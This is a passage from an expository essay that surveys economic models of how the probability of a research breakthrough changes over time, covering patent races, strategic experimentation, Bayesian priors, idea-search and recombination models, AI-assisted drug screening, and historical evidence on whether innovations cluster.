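More often, researchers learn that nobody has succeeded yet. In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997), firms that don't know the hazard grow more pessimistic over time, cut their research spending and may leave the race. Adding firms tends to make each one work harder at a given level of optimism, but it also makes them lose optimism sooner. Suppose a discovery has a 50% chance of being feasible and, if it is feasible, each firm has a hazard of 4% a year. Ten years of failure then lowers the probability that it is feasible to 40% with one firm and 12% with five. Because the two effects of adding firms oppose each other, Malueg and Tsutsui can't say in general whether a more crowded race has more spending per firm at a given date.

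Learning and progress can also push the hazard in opposite directions within one project. In the two-stage problem of the last section, with a hazard of 4% a year at each stage, the overall hazard climbs steadily. If there is also an even chance that the problem is impossible, the forecaster's hazard rises to about 0.87% a year after 32 years and then declines. It rises at first because the growing likelihood that researchers have finished the first stage outweighs the growing suspicion that the problem is impossible.

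### Free-riding on other teams' failures

In much public research, everyone can use a discovery once somebody has made it, so teams aren't racing for a single prize. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) analyse this case in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a choice between options whose payoffs people learn by trying them. Each of N teams divides its effort between a safe activity that pays s a year and a risky one that either works for every team or for none. If the risky activity works, it produces successes at rate λ and pays g a year on average, which is more than s. Otherwise it never pays anything. Every team sees all the results, so one success by any team shows them all that the risky activity works. Health authorities testing a new drug against an established one and oil companies exploring a new site are in roughly this position.

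If N teams put all their effort into the risky activity, the probability p that it works falls at Nλp(1 − p) a year. Keller and colleagues show that teams which maximise their joint payoff should continue until p reaches

p* = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs), where μ = r/λ and r is the discount rate.

A team that cared only about this year's income would stop earlier, at s/g. A team that looks ahead should go further because a success would be useful for years, and a group should go furthest because all its members could use the success.

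Suppose the safe activity pays $1 million a year and the risky one pays $2 million a year if it works, in which case each team working on it has a 20% annual hazard of a breakthrough. The discount rate is 5%, and p, the probability that the risky activity works, starts at 50%. A single team should stop when p falls to 16.7%, after about 8 years without a breakthrough. Four cooperating teams should stop at 5.6%, after about 14 team-years, or three and a half years each. If the risky activity works, the single team has a 20% chance of abandoning it too soon, and the four together have a 6% chance.

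When the four teams decide separately and behave alike, they also stop at 16.7%. However many teams there are, together they experiment no more than one team would alone. Each would rather the others paid for the next experiment, because it learns as much from their failures as from its own. When one more experiment is barely worthwhile for the group, the team running it would bear the full cost but get only a quarter of the benefit. The teams also hold back some effort before they stop, so they learn more slowly than they should.

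In this model, a team has no reason to experiment longer to encourage the others, because it can encourage them only by succeeding, and by then it has nothing left to learn from them. This result depends on a single success being conclusive. In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), where learning is more gradual, Keller and Rady find that teams do experiment longer to encourage each other in every equilibrium in which they act on their current beliefs.

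If the teams keep taking turns experimenting, doing less work at each turn, no team is ever the last to contribute, and together they can do nearly the efficient amount of experimenting, though still too slowly. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) give two teams different safe payoffs and find that, if the gap is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which the team with the better safe option experiments less. They suggest this as a reason why innovations often come from start-ups rather than market leaders.

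Bonatti and Hörner (2011), in *Collaborating*, study another form of free-riding, in which team members can't see how hard the others are working on a project that may never succeed. Members work less than they should and also put work off. Their effort declines but never stops while the project is unfinished, and the expected delay grows with the size of the team. Deadlines help, but better monitoring may not. *Projects with Uncertain Requirements and Deadlines* describes the underlying distribution of breakthrough times as an exponential with some probability at infinity, which is the two-point prior again.

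A forecaster who assumes constant effort will therefore read too much into a long period without results. If teams are waiting for each other, ten years without a result may contain only two or three years of serious attempts, and p should fall correspondingly less.

### Continuous priors and the Lomax distribution

Few people would describe their view of an unsolved problem as "2% a year or impossible". They might think that the rate could be 3%, or 0.3%, or 0.03%. A gamma distribution can represent such a belief. Its density is

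h(λ) = β^k λ^(k−1) exp(−βλ) / Γ(k),

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the total probability one. The mean is k/β and the variance is k/β². For a given mean, a smaller shape k means more uncertainty about the rate.

Substituting this prior into the survival function gives

S(t) = (β^k/Γ(k)) ∫ λ^(k−1) exp(−(β + t)λ) dλ = (β/(β + t))^k,

because the integral equals Γ(k)/(β + t)^k. The wait therefore follows a Lomax distribution. (For separate trials, a beta prior leads in the same way to the beta-geometric.) After t years of failure the belief is still a gamma distribution with shape k, but β has become β + t. The expected rate is

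m(t) = k/(β + t),

which looks like a plain success rate, as if the forecaster had already watched β years of similar work and counted k successes. Each further year of failure adds one to the denominator.

A Lomax wait has a heavy tail. Success is certain eventually, but if k is 1 or less, the mean wait is infinite. Each possible rate above zero gives a finite mean wait, but the small probability of extremely slow rates makes the average across all rates infinite.

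Basov and colleagues show that after a very long time t without success, the expected rate approaches 1/t under any continuous prior whose density is bounded and positive at a rate of zero. By then the failures have ruled out rates much above 1/t, and such a prior is almost flat over the tiny range that remains. Among gamma priors, only those with shape 1 meet the condition; with any other shape k, the expected rate approaches k/t. If the prior excludes every rate below some positive minimum, the expected rate levels off at that minimum. If it gives some probability to exactly zero and the rest to rates above a positive minimum, the expected rate falls exponentially. Forecasts for very old problems therefore depend on how much probability the prior places near zero, where people have the least experience to guide them.

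### Fifty years of failure

The table compares five priors for a project that researchers have worked on at a steady pace. All five start with an expected rate of 1% a year.

| Prior | Chance of 50 years of failure | Expected rate after 50 years | Chance of success in the next 16 years | The same, after 200 years of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate known to be 1% | 60.7% | 1.00% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
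| Gamma, shape 4 | 62.4% | 0.89% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| Gamma, shape 1 | 66.7% | 0.67% | 9.6% | 5.1% |
| 2% or zero, equal odds | 68.4% | 0.54% | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Gamma, shape ¼ | 76.0% | 0.33% | 4.7% | 1.7% |

With the gamma prior of shape 1, for example, β is 100 years, so after 50 years without success, the chance of no success in the next 16 years is 150/166, or 90.4%. With the two-point prior, a problem still unsolved after 50 years has a 26.9% chance of being solvable, and a solvable problem has a 27.4% chance of being solved within the next 16 years, so the chance of success in that period is 7.4%.

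The gamma prior of shape 1 and the two-point prior start with the same mean and variance, so their expected rates begin to fall at the same speed. Under the gamma prior, continued failure makes high rates less likely and narrows the forecaster's beliefs, so the decline slows to 0.0044 percentage points a year by year 50. The expected rate is then still falling by 0.0079 percentage points a year under the two-point prior, because the forecaster remains quite unsure whether the rate is 2% or zero.

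The shape parameter within the gamma family matters more here than the choice between these two families. Changing it from 4 to ¼ cuts the 16-year probability from 13.0% to 4.7%. After 200 years the two-point prior gives the lowest figure in the table, because by then the forecaster is 98% sure the problem is impossible.

### Setting a prize when ideas may be scarce

A funder who can't direct the research may still be able to offer a reward. Basov and colleagues, developing Erkal and Scotchmer's (2009) *Scarcity of Ideas and R&D Options*, suppose that ideas for filling a particular need come to random people at a constant rate λ. Each idea has a random cost, and the person who has the idea either pays that cost and claims the reward or forgets the idea. The funder never learns about the forgotten ideas.

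If the funder knows λ, the best reward is constant and lower than the full value of the innovation, because a moderate reward screens out expensive ideas and lets the funder wait for a cheaper one. Suppose the innovation is worth $100 million, the discount rate is 5%, and the costs of ideas are spread evenly between zero and $200 million. The best reward is about $62 million if an idea arrives every five years on average, and about $83 million if one arrives every twenty years, because the wait for another idea is then much longer.

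When λ, the arrival rate of ideas, is unknown, an unclaimed reward is evidence that ideas are scarce, and the evidence is stronger if the reward was more generous. If F is the share of ideas worth pursuing at the reward on offer, the probability of no innovation is exp(−λφ), where φ is the sum of F over time. The funder therefore learns as much from ten years without innovation when a tenth of ideas are worth pursuing as from one year without innovation when all of them are.

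The best reward rises with the wait, approaching the full value of the innovation. Erkal and Scotchmer had already found that the cost society should tolerate rises in the same way. At each moment the best reward is lower than it would be if the funder treated the current estimate of λ as certain, because waiting has the added benefit of showing how scarce ideas are. Similarly, an inventor can argue under patent law that an invention wasn't obvious by showing that it met a "long-felt need". Basov and colleagues note that this inference makes sense only if the arrival rate was unknown.

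A rising reward tempts people to hold an idea back until it pays better. Erkal and Scotchmer find that stored ideas can be valuable to society, which may want them once it has become more pessimistic. Holding an idea back is also risky, because someone else may fill the need first.

Malueg and Tsutsui's firms spend less as they grow more pessimistic, whereas the funder in the prize model should offer more, because money has a different effect in each model. In a race, spending creates the chance of success, so firms that lower their estimate of the hazard expect less from each dollar. In the prize model, ideas arrive at the same rate whatever the funder pays, and a higher reward only leads people to develop more of them. The case for raising rewards on old problems is therefore weak where laboratories and staff, rather than ideas, are in short supply.

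### A bad approach or a hard problem

When an approach fails, the problem may be hard, or the researcher may have picked the wrong approach. The models so far consider only the first possibility. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, adds the second by modeling a researcher who can pay a cost at any time to think of a new approach. Each approach is either valid or flawed. A valid approach succeeds at a higher rate if the problem is easy than if it is hard, and a flawed one never succeeds. The researcher can't directly observe whether an approach is valid or whether the problem is easy.

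If the researcher knows how difficult the problem is, the best plan is to work on each approach for a fixed amount of time, then drop it for good and think of another. If the difficulty is uncertain, the best plan is to work on the first approach for a while, give the second the same amount of effort, and then go back to the first, dividing effort between the two before paying to develop a third. The researcher adds each later approach only after putting more effort into every existing one.

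In Wu's example, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy (a rate of 2 per unit of time) or hard (a rate of 1). If the first approach hasn't succeeded by time 1.06, the researcher leaves it. By Wu's formulas, its chance of being valid has then fallen to 41%, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 60%. The researcher next tries the second approach for just as long without success. This raises the chance that the problem is hard to 69%, and the first approach's chance of being valid goes back up to 43%, because a valid approach is more likely to fail for that long if the problem is hard. From 2.12 to 2.25, the researcher works on both approaches.

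However, the expected rate of success on the first approach keeps falling while the second one fails. The researcher returns to the first because a third approach has also become less attractive, and thinking of it would cost something.

A forecaster's hazard can jump upwards in this model. When the researcher first switches approach, it doubles from 0.52 to 1.05 per unit of time. The falling-hazard result holds for a line of work with a fixed rate, so a field that keeps producing new lines may not show a steady decline. Very long failure can also make people less sure that the problem is hard. If a researcher has worked on two approaches for so long that both must be flawed, their failure reveals almost nothing about how quickly a valid approach would succeed. With five units of effort on each, the probability that the problem is hard is back to 51%. Wu's researcher never stops looking for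 new approaches as long as hard problems can be solved at some positive rate. If hard problems are impossible, there is a maximum number of approaches worth trying.

Wu gives AGI as an example of this double uncertainty, since a computer scientist may know neither which architecture would produce it nor at what scale.

### Results that arrive late

The other complication is that experiments take time to report. The median new drug takes 7.3 years to go from its first human trial to approval, according to figures cited by Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*. In their model, investors decide one after another how much to put into a technology that may or may not work, and each result arrives after a fixed lag Δ. If a unit of investment costs α and produces success at rate λ when the technology works, a lone investor who would earn 1 from success needs the probability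 that it works to be above

(α/λ) exp(rΔ).

The lag raises this threshold, because the reward comes later and r discounts it.

Without a lag, everyone invests fully until belief falls to the threshold, and then investment stops for good. With a lag, an investor also has to consider earlier investments whose results have not yet arrived, because one of them might win the prize first. Klein and colleagues work through a case with α = 0.2, λ = 0.7, almost no discounting and a lag of one year, which puts the threshold at 29%. If investors begin with 40% confidence, they invest fully for the first half-year or so and then stop, although they have seen no results and are still 40% confident. The first results arrive at the end of the year. If these are failures, later investors are less confident but face fewer rivals, and they invest about 40% of their resources. The pattern then repeats with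 smaller amounts. If investors begin with 90% confidence, investment declines without any breaks.

Klein and colleagues illustrate this with the search for planets around ordinary stars. Several teams had been searching since the 1970s, and in 1990 Michel Mayor began developing a new spectrograph. Didier Queloz joined him as a doctoral student in 1992, when years of failure had lowered hopes but had also driven competitors away. In 1995 the two announced that they had found a planet. The story fits the model's reasoning, but one success chosen in hindsight can't show that joining was a good choice at the time.

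Each investor in this model acts only once, so nobody gains by waiting to learn from others, and total investment is the same as a single funding agency would choose, but the investors put in too much of it early on. An observer who saw funding stop halfway through the first year might conclude that investors had lost faith in the technology, when they were worried that someone else had already succeeded.

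A lag also makes a recent lack of results less informative. In the fifty-year example, if every result takes ten years to appear, only the first 40 years are known to have produced no success. The chance of success in the next 16 years rises from 9.6% to 10.3% under the gamma prior of shape 1, and from 7.4% to 8.5% under the two-point prior.

### Where the priors come from

Economists have chosen these priors largely because they make the models solvable. With a two-point prior, a single probability summarises everything researchers have learned. A gamma prior is still a gamma distribution after every failure. Klein and colleagues say that they let one success settle the question to keep the model tractable, and that gradual learning may suit research better. Basov and colleagues don't commit to a particular formula, but they take the funder's initial beliefs as given.

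The history of one unsolved problem does little to correct a bad choice of prior. In the table above, 50 years of failure has a probability of 61% if the rate is known to be 1% a year, and 76% under the gamma prior of shape ¼. Someone who initially considered the two equally likely would therefore assign them probabilities of 44% and 56% after those 50 years, even though they imply very different chances of a breakthrough in the next 16 years, 14.8% and 4.7%. Choosing between them would require records of many comparable problems, including unsolved ones, and few of these models come with a prior estimated from such records.

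Most of the models also assume that everyone starts with the same prior. In practice some researchers are more hopeful than others, and the pessimists leave first. The people still working on a fifty-year-old problem are therefore likely to be those who began with the highest estimates of the rate. Their willingness to continue is weaker evidence that the problem is solvable than it would be if everyone had started with the same prior.

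## Models of search among ideas

In the models described so far, economists assume a hazard rate, or a prior over one. In search models, they derive the hazard rate from a description of how research is done. Researchers try ideas of varying quality, keep the best one so far, and have a breakthrough when an idea is good enough. Evenson and Kislev published such a model in 1976, and *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) builds a theory of patents and economic growth on it.

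In Kortum's model, the quality of each new idea is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and an inventor can patent an idea only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. Because the distribution is fixed, researchers have to try more ideas to find a better technique as the best existing one improves.

### The wait for a new record

Suppose researchers have tried n ideas whose qualities are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each idea is equally likely to be the best, so the nth is the best so far with probability 1/n. Similarly, the best of the first m ideas is among the first n with probability n/m, and in that case none of the ideas after the nth sets a record. Therefore

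P(no new record between n draws and m draws) = n/m.

This is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. The result holds for any continuous distribution of quality, because only the ranking of the ideas matters. Going from 1,000 ideas to 2,000 gives a 50% chance of a new record, and so does going from a million to two million. A 1% rise in the total number of ideas has about a 1% chance of producing a record.

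A field that has tried ideas at a steady pace for 50 years therefore has a 24% chance of a new record in the next 16 years. The gamma prior of shape 1 gave only 9.6% for the same period in the last section's 50-year example, because using that prior is equivalent to having already seen another 100 years of similar work.

Someone who knew the distribution and the current best would know the chance that the next idea beats it, and this chance would stay the same until a new record came. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves that after a large number K of draws the chance is about ε/K, where ε is random and exponentially distributed with mean 1. After 1,000 draws, the chance is below one in 9,500 in 10% of cases and above one in 430 in another 10%. An outsider who doesn't know ε faces a constant but unknown hazard, like the forecasters in the last section. The exponential distribution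 is a gamma distribution with shape 1, and averaging over ε gives n/m again.

However, an outsider who sees only which ideas set records learns nothing from a long period without one. After 1,000 draws, the next has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the best so far, whether the last record came at the 10th draw or the 999th. The hazard falls as researchers try more ideas, regardless of when they last succeeded.

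### How big the improvements are

The distribution of quality does affect how much better each new record is. The table shows the average quality of the best idea under three distributions.

| Distribution of quality | Best of 1,000 ideas | Best of a million ideas | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 13.5 | 135 | 10 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 1.9 |
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

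In all three cases, researchers break the record about seven times as they go from 1,000 ideas to a million. Under the Pareto distribution, one new record in eight at least doubles the previous best, however many ideas researchers have already tried. Under the exponential distribution, only about one in 500 does so after 1,000 ideas, and the share keeps shrinking as researchers try more. A forecaster who counts only large improvements as breakthroughs therefore needs to know the distribution's upper tail, which describes the rare, very good ideas that nobody has seen yet.

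Kortum infers the tail of the distribution of idea quality from economic data. Patents had come at a roughly constant rate while productivity grew at a roughly constant percentage rate. If inventors patent a fixed share of improvements, the average patent must have been a roughly constant percentage improvement. He shows that this requires idea quality to follow a Pareto distribution. If the probability that an idea's quality exceeds x is x^(−k), the best of K ideas is typically near K^(1/k), the level where K × x^(−k) = 1. (This k is the exponent of the Pareto tail, not the gamma shape of the last section.) Productivity then grows at 1/k times the growth rate of the total number of ideas tried. With k = 3, researchers need to try eight times as many ideas to double the quality of the best one.

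### Reaching a fixed standard

A working fusion reactor has to produce more energy than it uses, a fixed standard that doesn't depend on how good the previous reactor was. Let Q be the quality a breakthrough requires. With the same Pareto tail, each idea succeeds with probability p = Q^(−k). If researchers know Q, each idea's chance of success is known and constant, as in the memoryless models of patent races.

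Usually nobody knows Q. Suppose that ln Q has an exponential prior with rate c, so that the probability that Q exceeds q is q^(−c). A small p means a large Q, so for any y between 0 and 1,

P(p ≤ y) = P(Q ≥ y^(−1/k)) = y^(c/k).

This is a beta distribution with parameters c/k and 1. Let s = c/k. After n failures, the second parameter has risen to n + 1, and the next idea succeeds with probability

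s/(n + 1 + s).

The number of draws therefore follows a beta-geometric distribution. For large n, the probability of no success in n draws is close to Γ(1 + s) × n^(−s), where Γ is the gamma function. Given n failures, the probability of still having no success after m draws in total is about (n/m)^s.

Each 1% increase in the number of ideas therefore has about an s% chance of success. With c = 1 and k = 3, s is one third, and doubling the number of ideas gives a 21% chance. If c = k, s is 1 and the result matches the rule for records, because the required quality then has the same distribution as the quality of the ideas. Researchers are then effectively trying to beat one earlier idea of unknown quality.

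This derivation assumes that the distribution of ideas doesn't change, that researchers recognise a success when they see it, and that draws are independent, so a near miss brings researchers no closer to success. The Pareto tail isn't essential, because the same result follows whenever the logarithm of the average number of draws needed has an exponential prior.

That prior is convenient, but little evidence supports it. It gives a lot of weight to very easy problems. If s is one third, the first idea has a one in four chance of success. A forecaster can correct this by setting a minimum for Q, which lowers the early chances of success but leaves (n/m)^s almost unchanged once researchers have tried many more ideas than the easiest possible version of the problem would need. Changing the prior's upper tail has a more lasting effect. For example, if ln Q is normally distributed, the chance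 of success per 1% increase keeps rising instead of settling at s%.

### Counting research in percentages

Growth economists often skip the individual draws and relate technology directly to the number of researchers. Their idea production function is

dA/dt = δLA^φ,

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If φ is positive, existing technology makes further progress easier. If it is negative, researchers have already found the easier ideas and progress becomes harder. Jones uses an equation of this kind, with φ below 1, for the speed at which researchers evaluate new ingredients for ideas.

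Moving A^φ to the other side and integrating gives

A^(1−φ) = A₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ)δR,

where A₀ is the starting level and R is cumulative research, the total researcher-years since the start. Once R is large enough for the starting level not to matter, A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)). A 1% rise in cumulative research then raises technology by about 1/(1 − φ)%, whether the field has accumulated a thousand researcher-years or a million.

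Now suppose that every 1% rise in technology has the same chance, c%, of producing the breakthrough. Every 1% rise in cumulative research then also has a constant chance, c/(1 − φ)%. If cumulative research rises from R₁ to R₂ without a breakthrough before then, the probability that the problem is still unsolved at R₂ is

(R₁/R₂)^(c/(1−φ)).

This gives a reason to define a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years, as Davidson does. With c = 1, doubling cumulative research gives a 21% chance of the breakthrough if φ is −2, a 50% chance if φ is 0 and a 75% chance if φ is 0.5.

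When φ equals 1, technology grows exponentially with cumulative research, so each 1% rise takes the same number of researcher-years. The hazard per researcher-year is then constant, as in the patent-race models. The choice between counting researcher-years and counting percentage increases therefore depends partly on whether progress gets harder as technology advances.

The production function and the search model agree closely. In Kortum's Pareto case, technology rises with the number of draws to the power 1/k, which corresponds to 1 − φ = k, so c/(1 − φ) is the same exponent s as before. The production function leaves out luck in the draws. When s is one third, including luck multiplies by 0.89 the probability that the problem is still unsolved after any large number of draws. This supports Cotton-Barratt's view that luck requires only a small correction when people are very unsure how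 hard a problem is.

Deciding which past research to count is a bigger difficulty. Suppose a field has used 10,000 researcher-years and is about to use another 10,000. If only its own work counts, the total doubles, and with an exponent of 1 the chance of a breakthrough is 50%. If earlier work in neighbouring fields counts as another 90,000 researcher-years, the total rises by only 10% and the chance falls to 9%. Duplicated work causes a similar problem. Jones allows for it by raising the number of researchers to a power λ. If λ is one half, six times as many researchers make progress only about 2.4 times as fast.

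### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) reports that research employment in the United States grew sixfold over about four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. Patents per researcher must therefore have fallen by about five sixths. In models such as Aghion and Howitt's, where the rate of innovation is proportional to the amount of research, productivity growth should have risen sixfold. With φ below 1, steady growth in the number of researchers should produce a constant rate of productivity growth.

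Researchers usually cite Bloom and co-authors (2020) for the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) cite this work when discussing why productivity growth has been disappointing despite exponential growth in research spending. They suggest that research has moved to more complex problems, many of them in biology, where scientists lack the kind of predictive theory that physics gave earlier inventors.

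Patents per researcher may also have declined because inventors became less inclined to patent. Kortum concluded in earlier work that this was part of the explanation, although surveys of research managers didn't support it. The decline doesn't seem to come from research moving into industries that patent little, because Kortum reports that patents fell relative to real research spending in every American manufacturing industry with data.

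The link between research and productivity is also uncertain. When Kortum calibrates his model to match the growth of research and productivity, the predicted share of resources going to research is too large at moderate discount rates. When he instead uses statistical estimates of how strongly productivity responds to past research, he can match that share, but industrial research then accounts for only 10–20% of productivity growth. So the data support φ below 1 for the economy as a whole if the production function is roughly right, but they are a poor basis for choosing the exponent for a single field.

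### Combining old ideas

Many new ideas are combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. Jones cites research by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, which found that the share of American patents that combine existing technologies in a new way rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades.

In Weitzman's 1998 model of recombinant growth, as Jones describes it, possible combinations of ideas multiply so fast that researchers never run short of them, and growth depends on how many they can process. Most combinations are presumably useless, like chicken ice cream, an example Jones credits to the economist George Akerlof.

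Jones brings Weitzman's combinations into Kortum's search model. If each of N ingredients can be in or out of a recipe, there are 2^N possible recipes. Researchers add ingredients one at a time and evaluate every recipe that the new ingredient makes possible. Each ingredient therefore doubles the number of draws, so by the rule for records it has a 50% chance of producing the best recipe so far, however many ingredients came before it.

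The hazard per recipe falls as the number of recipes grows, but the hazard per ingredient is constant. The same is true of a breakthrough at a fixed standard. Once there are many recipes, each new ingredient has a chance of about 1 − 2^(−s) of producing the breakthrough, or 21% when s is one third. For the same search, a forecaster would therefore use a memoryless distribution when counting ingredients and a long-tailed one when counting recipes.

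Combinations also remove the need for a Pareto tail. If quality has an exponential distribution, the quality of the best of K recipes grows in proportion to ln K, which is N ln 2, so productivity grows at the same percentage rate as the number of ingredients. A normal distribution also gives steady exponential growth, but at half that rate. With a log-normal distribution the growth rate keeps rising, while with a Gompertz distribution, which has a very thin tail, productivity rises by only a constant amount each year.

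Jones proposes a way to test his model against Kortum's. In Kortum's model, which has a Pareto tail, each valuable idea is a large improvement, so a constant number of them each year is enough for steady growth. The improvements are smaller in Jones's thin-tailed model, so the number per year has to rise exponentially to keep growth steady. Jones reports that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favours his model.

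The flow of patents in Kortum's data appeared constant, partly because he counted only inventions whose owners sought protection first in the United States. He notes that the total number of patents granted there would trend clearly upward, because foreign inventors were patenting much more. Patent counts also depend on the law and on firms' habits, so they are only a rough guide to how often researchers find valuable ideas.

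Agrawal and colleagues object that Jones's model requires researchers to evaluate every possible recipe. A hundred ingredients give about 10^30 recipes, far more than anyone could test, so researchers have to choose which combinations to try.

### Testing the most promising ideas first

Agrawal and colleagues model this choice for a drug company looking for a molecule that binds to a particular protein. A predictive model, which could be a scientist's theory or intuition, or an AI system, gives each candidate a probability of success. The company tests the candidates from most to least promising, and stops when one works or when the next is not worth the cost of testing.

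The list of probabilities in descending order is the hazard function, and the survival function follows from it as for any series of trials. The hazard falls from test to test because the company tries its best candidates first, whereas in the models of the last section it fell because each failure made the whole problem look harder. These two causes are hard to tell apart from the outside, but a company that has used up its best candidates may benefit from a better way of ranking the rest, while a company whose problem is impossible would not. Since the company may stop before it succeeds, a discovery isn't certain even in the long run.

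For example, suppose an old predictive model gives eight candidates independent chances of success of 10%, 8%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 2%. A test costs 4% of the value of a success, so the company is willing to test up to five candidates, stopping at the first success. It has a 29.0% chance of success, runs 4.2 tests on average and expects a profit of 12% of the value of a success.

A better AI system separates good candidates from bad ones more sharply, assigning them chances of success of 25%, 5%, 3%, 2%, 2%, 1%, 1% and 1%. The company now tests at most two candidates and averages 1.75 tests. Its expected profit rises to about 22% of the prize, but its chance of success falls to 28.8% because it stops sooner. Five tests would have given it a 34% chance. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, for a fixed maximum number of tests, better prediction makes innovation more likely, faster and cheaper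 if it raises the accumulated hazard at every position in the ranking. When companies also adjust how long they search, better prediction may make a discovery less likely.

The hazard can rise when successes differ in value. Suppose one design has a 10% chance of being worth $100 million, another has a 50% chance of being worth $20 million, each test costs $1 million, and the company stops after its first success. Both designs are worth $10 million on average before the cost of testing. Testing the riskier design first gives an expected profit of $17.1 million, compared with $13.5 million in the other order. The hazard then rises from 10% on the first test to 50% on the second. Agrawal and colleagues take this preference for trying risky options early from Weitzman's 1979 general model of search.

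Better predictions also make testing the bottleneck. If each test takes a year, a company that runs five at once has an answer after one year but pays for all five. Running them one at a time lets the company stop at the first success but may take five years. Agrawal and colleagues find that faster tests help the one-at-a-time approach more. They discuss "self-driving labs", in which an AI system proposes a hypothesis, a robot tests it and the AI system learns from the result. To estimate a hazard per year, a forecaster therefore needs to know the speed of testing as well as the quality of the predictions.

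### Near and distant ideas

In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) let firms choose how different the ideas they combine should be. Successful combinations arrive as a Poisson process. Combining more distant ideas succeeds less often but improves technology more. AI performs a share α of research tasks and helps most with distant combinations. Under the formula used in their simulation, automating half of the tasks raises the success rate by 65% for ideas one unit apart and by 172% for ideas two units apart.

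Firms respond at first by attempting more distant combinations. But AI also helps their competitors, which shortens the time before the next innovation ends an innovator's profits. A distant combination makes this worse for the innovator because it opens up more opportunities for followers. In the main simulation, the distance that firms choose rises until AI does about 80% of research tasks and then falls. With different parameters, the distance peaks when AI does about 25% of tasks, and growth starts to slow after about 70%. If distant combinations created no extra opportunities for followers, more automation would never reduce the distance.

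These percentages come from assumed parameter values, so they aren't forecasts. But in the model, the total rate of innovation can rise while firms turn away from the most ambitious projects. A forecaster interested in one distant breakthrough therefore can't assume that its hazard rises in line with the number of discoveries.

The empirical evidence that Bazzichi and colleagues review is mixed. In a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, Hao and co-authors found that researchers who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. That figure would overstate AI's effect if more productive researchers were quicker to adopt it. They also found that the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. But Hill and Stein found that after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, basic research grew more on proteins whose structures had been unknown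 than on those whose structures were already known.

Carnehl and Schneider (2024), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, use a question's distance from existing knowledge to explain both its value and its difficulty. Questions lie along a line, and their answers follow a Brownian path, a random curve on which neighbouring points tend to have similar values. Known answers therefore help researchers guess the answers to nearby questions. For a question beyond the outermost one already answered, the variance of the answer equals the distance between the two questions. A researcher searches a range of possible answers centred on the best guess and succeeds if the true answer lies inside it.

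If the researcher searches one unit on either side of the best guess, the chance of success is 68% at a distance of 1, 38% at a distance of 4 and 8% at a distance of 100. The cost of a search is proportional to the square of its width. Keeping a 68% chance at a distance of 4 requires a search twice as wide as at a distance of 1, and so costs four times as much.

The value of an answer at first rises with its distance from existing knowledge, because it helps people make decisions about more of the questions in between. If the answer is too far away, people's guesses about the questions in between become too vague to use. Beyond the current frontier, the most valuable distance is three times the variance at which people stop relying on a guess. Researchers who pay for their own searches choose closer questions.

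The question certainly has an answer, so ruling out some possibilities makes the others more likely. The drug company, by contrast, has no guarantee that any of its candidates works, and its hazard falls. Here, the hazard would rise if researchers kept widening their search at a steady pace, nearly doubling by the time they had searched one standard deviation either side of the best guess. But a wider search costs more in Carnehl and Schneider's model, so researchers stop at some point and miss answers that are very different from what they expected.

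A discovery elsewhere can also make an old question easier. Suppose a question lies 4 units beyond the frontier, and someone then answers another question 8 units beyond it. The variance for the first question falls from 4 to 2, and the chance that a search of the same width succeeds rises from 38% to 52%. Carnehl and Schneider call research on such distant questions "moonshots". A moonshot has little immediate value, but it gives later researchers a better chance of answering the questions between it and existing knowledge. Carnehl and Schneider find that a patient funder should pay for moonshots when research costs are neither very low nor very high.

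## What the historical record shows

Theory allows the hazard rate to rise, fall or stay flat, so choosing between the models requires evidence. Lists of major innovations show how often breakthroughs occur across an economy. Lists of old problems show how long particular goals stay open, and archives of individual projects show when researchers gave up.

### Do major innovations come in clusters?

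In 1975 the economist Gerhard Mensch argued that radical innovations come in clusters and that depressions cause them. In his account, firms have little reason to gamble on new products while existing ones earn good profits, but become desperate enough to try when profits fall. Supporters of "long waves", supposed economic cycles of about fifty years, used such clusters to explain the upswings. If they were right, the chance of a breakthrough in a given year would depend on the economy's position in the cycle, and a forecaster could predict which decades would produce more breakthroughs.

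Silverberg's survey of the debate, *Long Waves* (2003), reports that critics attacked Mensch for relying on a list of inventions that its compilers had never meant to be a representative sample. Kleinknecht later pooled several lists and counted an innovation more than once if it appeared on more than one list, as a rough way of giving important innovations more weight.

The statistical methods were also weak. Kleinknecht and Solomou used t-tests and z-tests, which assume normally distributed data, but yearly counts of major innovations are small whole numbers and often zero. Silverberg argues that the right baseline is a Poisson process. Kleinknecht and Solomou also divided the record into periods, usually following dates proposed for the long waves. This can make chance variation look like a pattern, because even a steady Poisson process produces more innovations in some decades than in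 others. With an average of two innovations a year, the busiest of twenty decades will typically have about 28 and the quietest about 12.

In 1993 Silverberg and Lehnert repeated the exercise with tests designed for Poisson data. They found that the arrival rate grew by 0.5% to 1% a year, depending on the list of innovations. Such a trend can look like clustering, because recent decades have more innovations than early ones. After they removed the trend, the excess variation was much smaller but still statistically significant.

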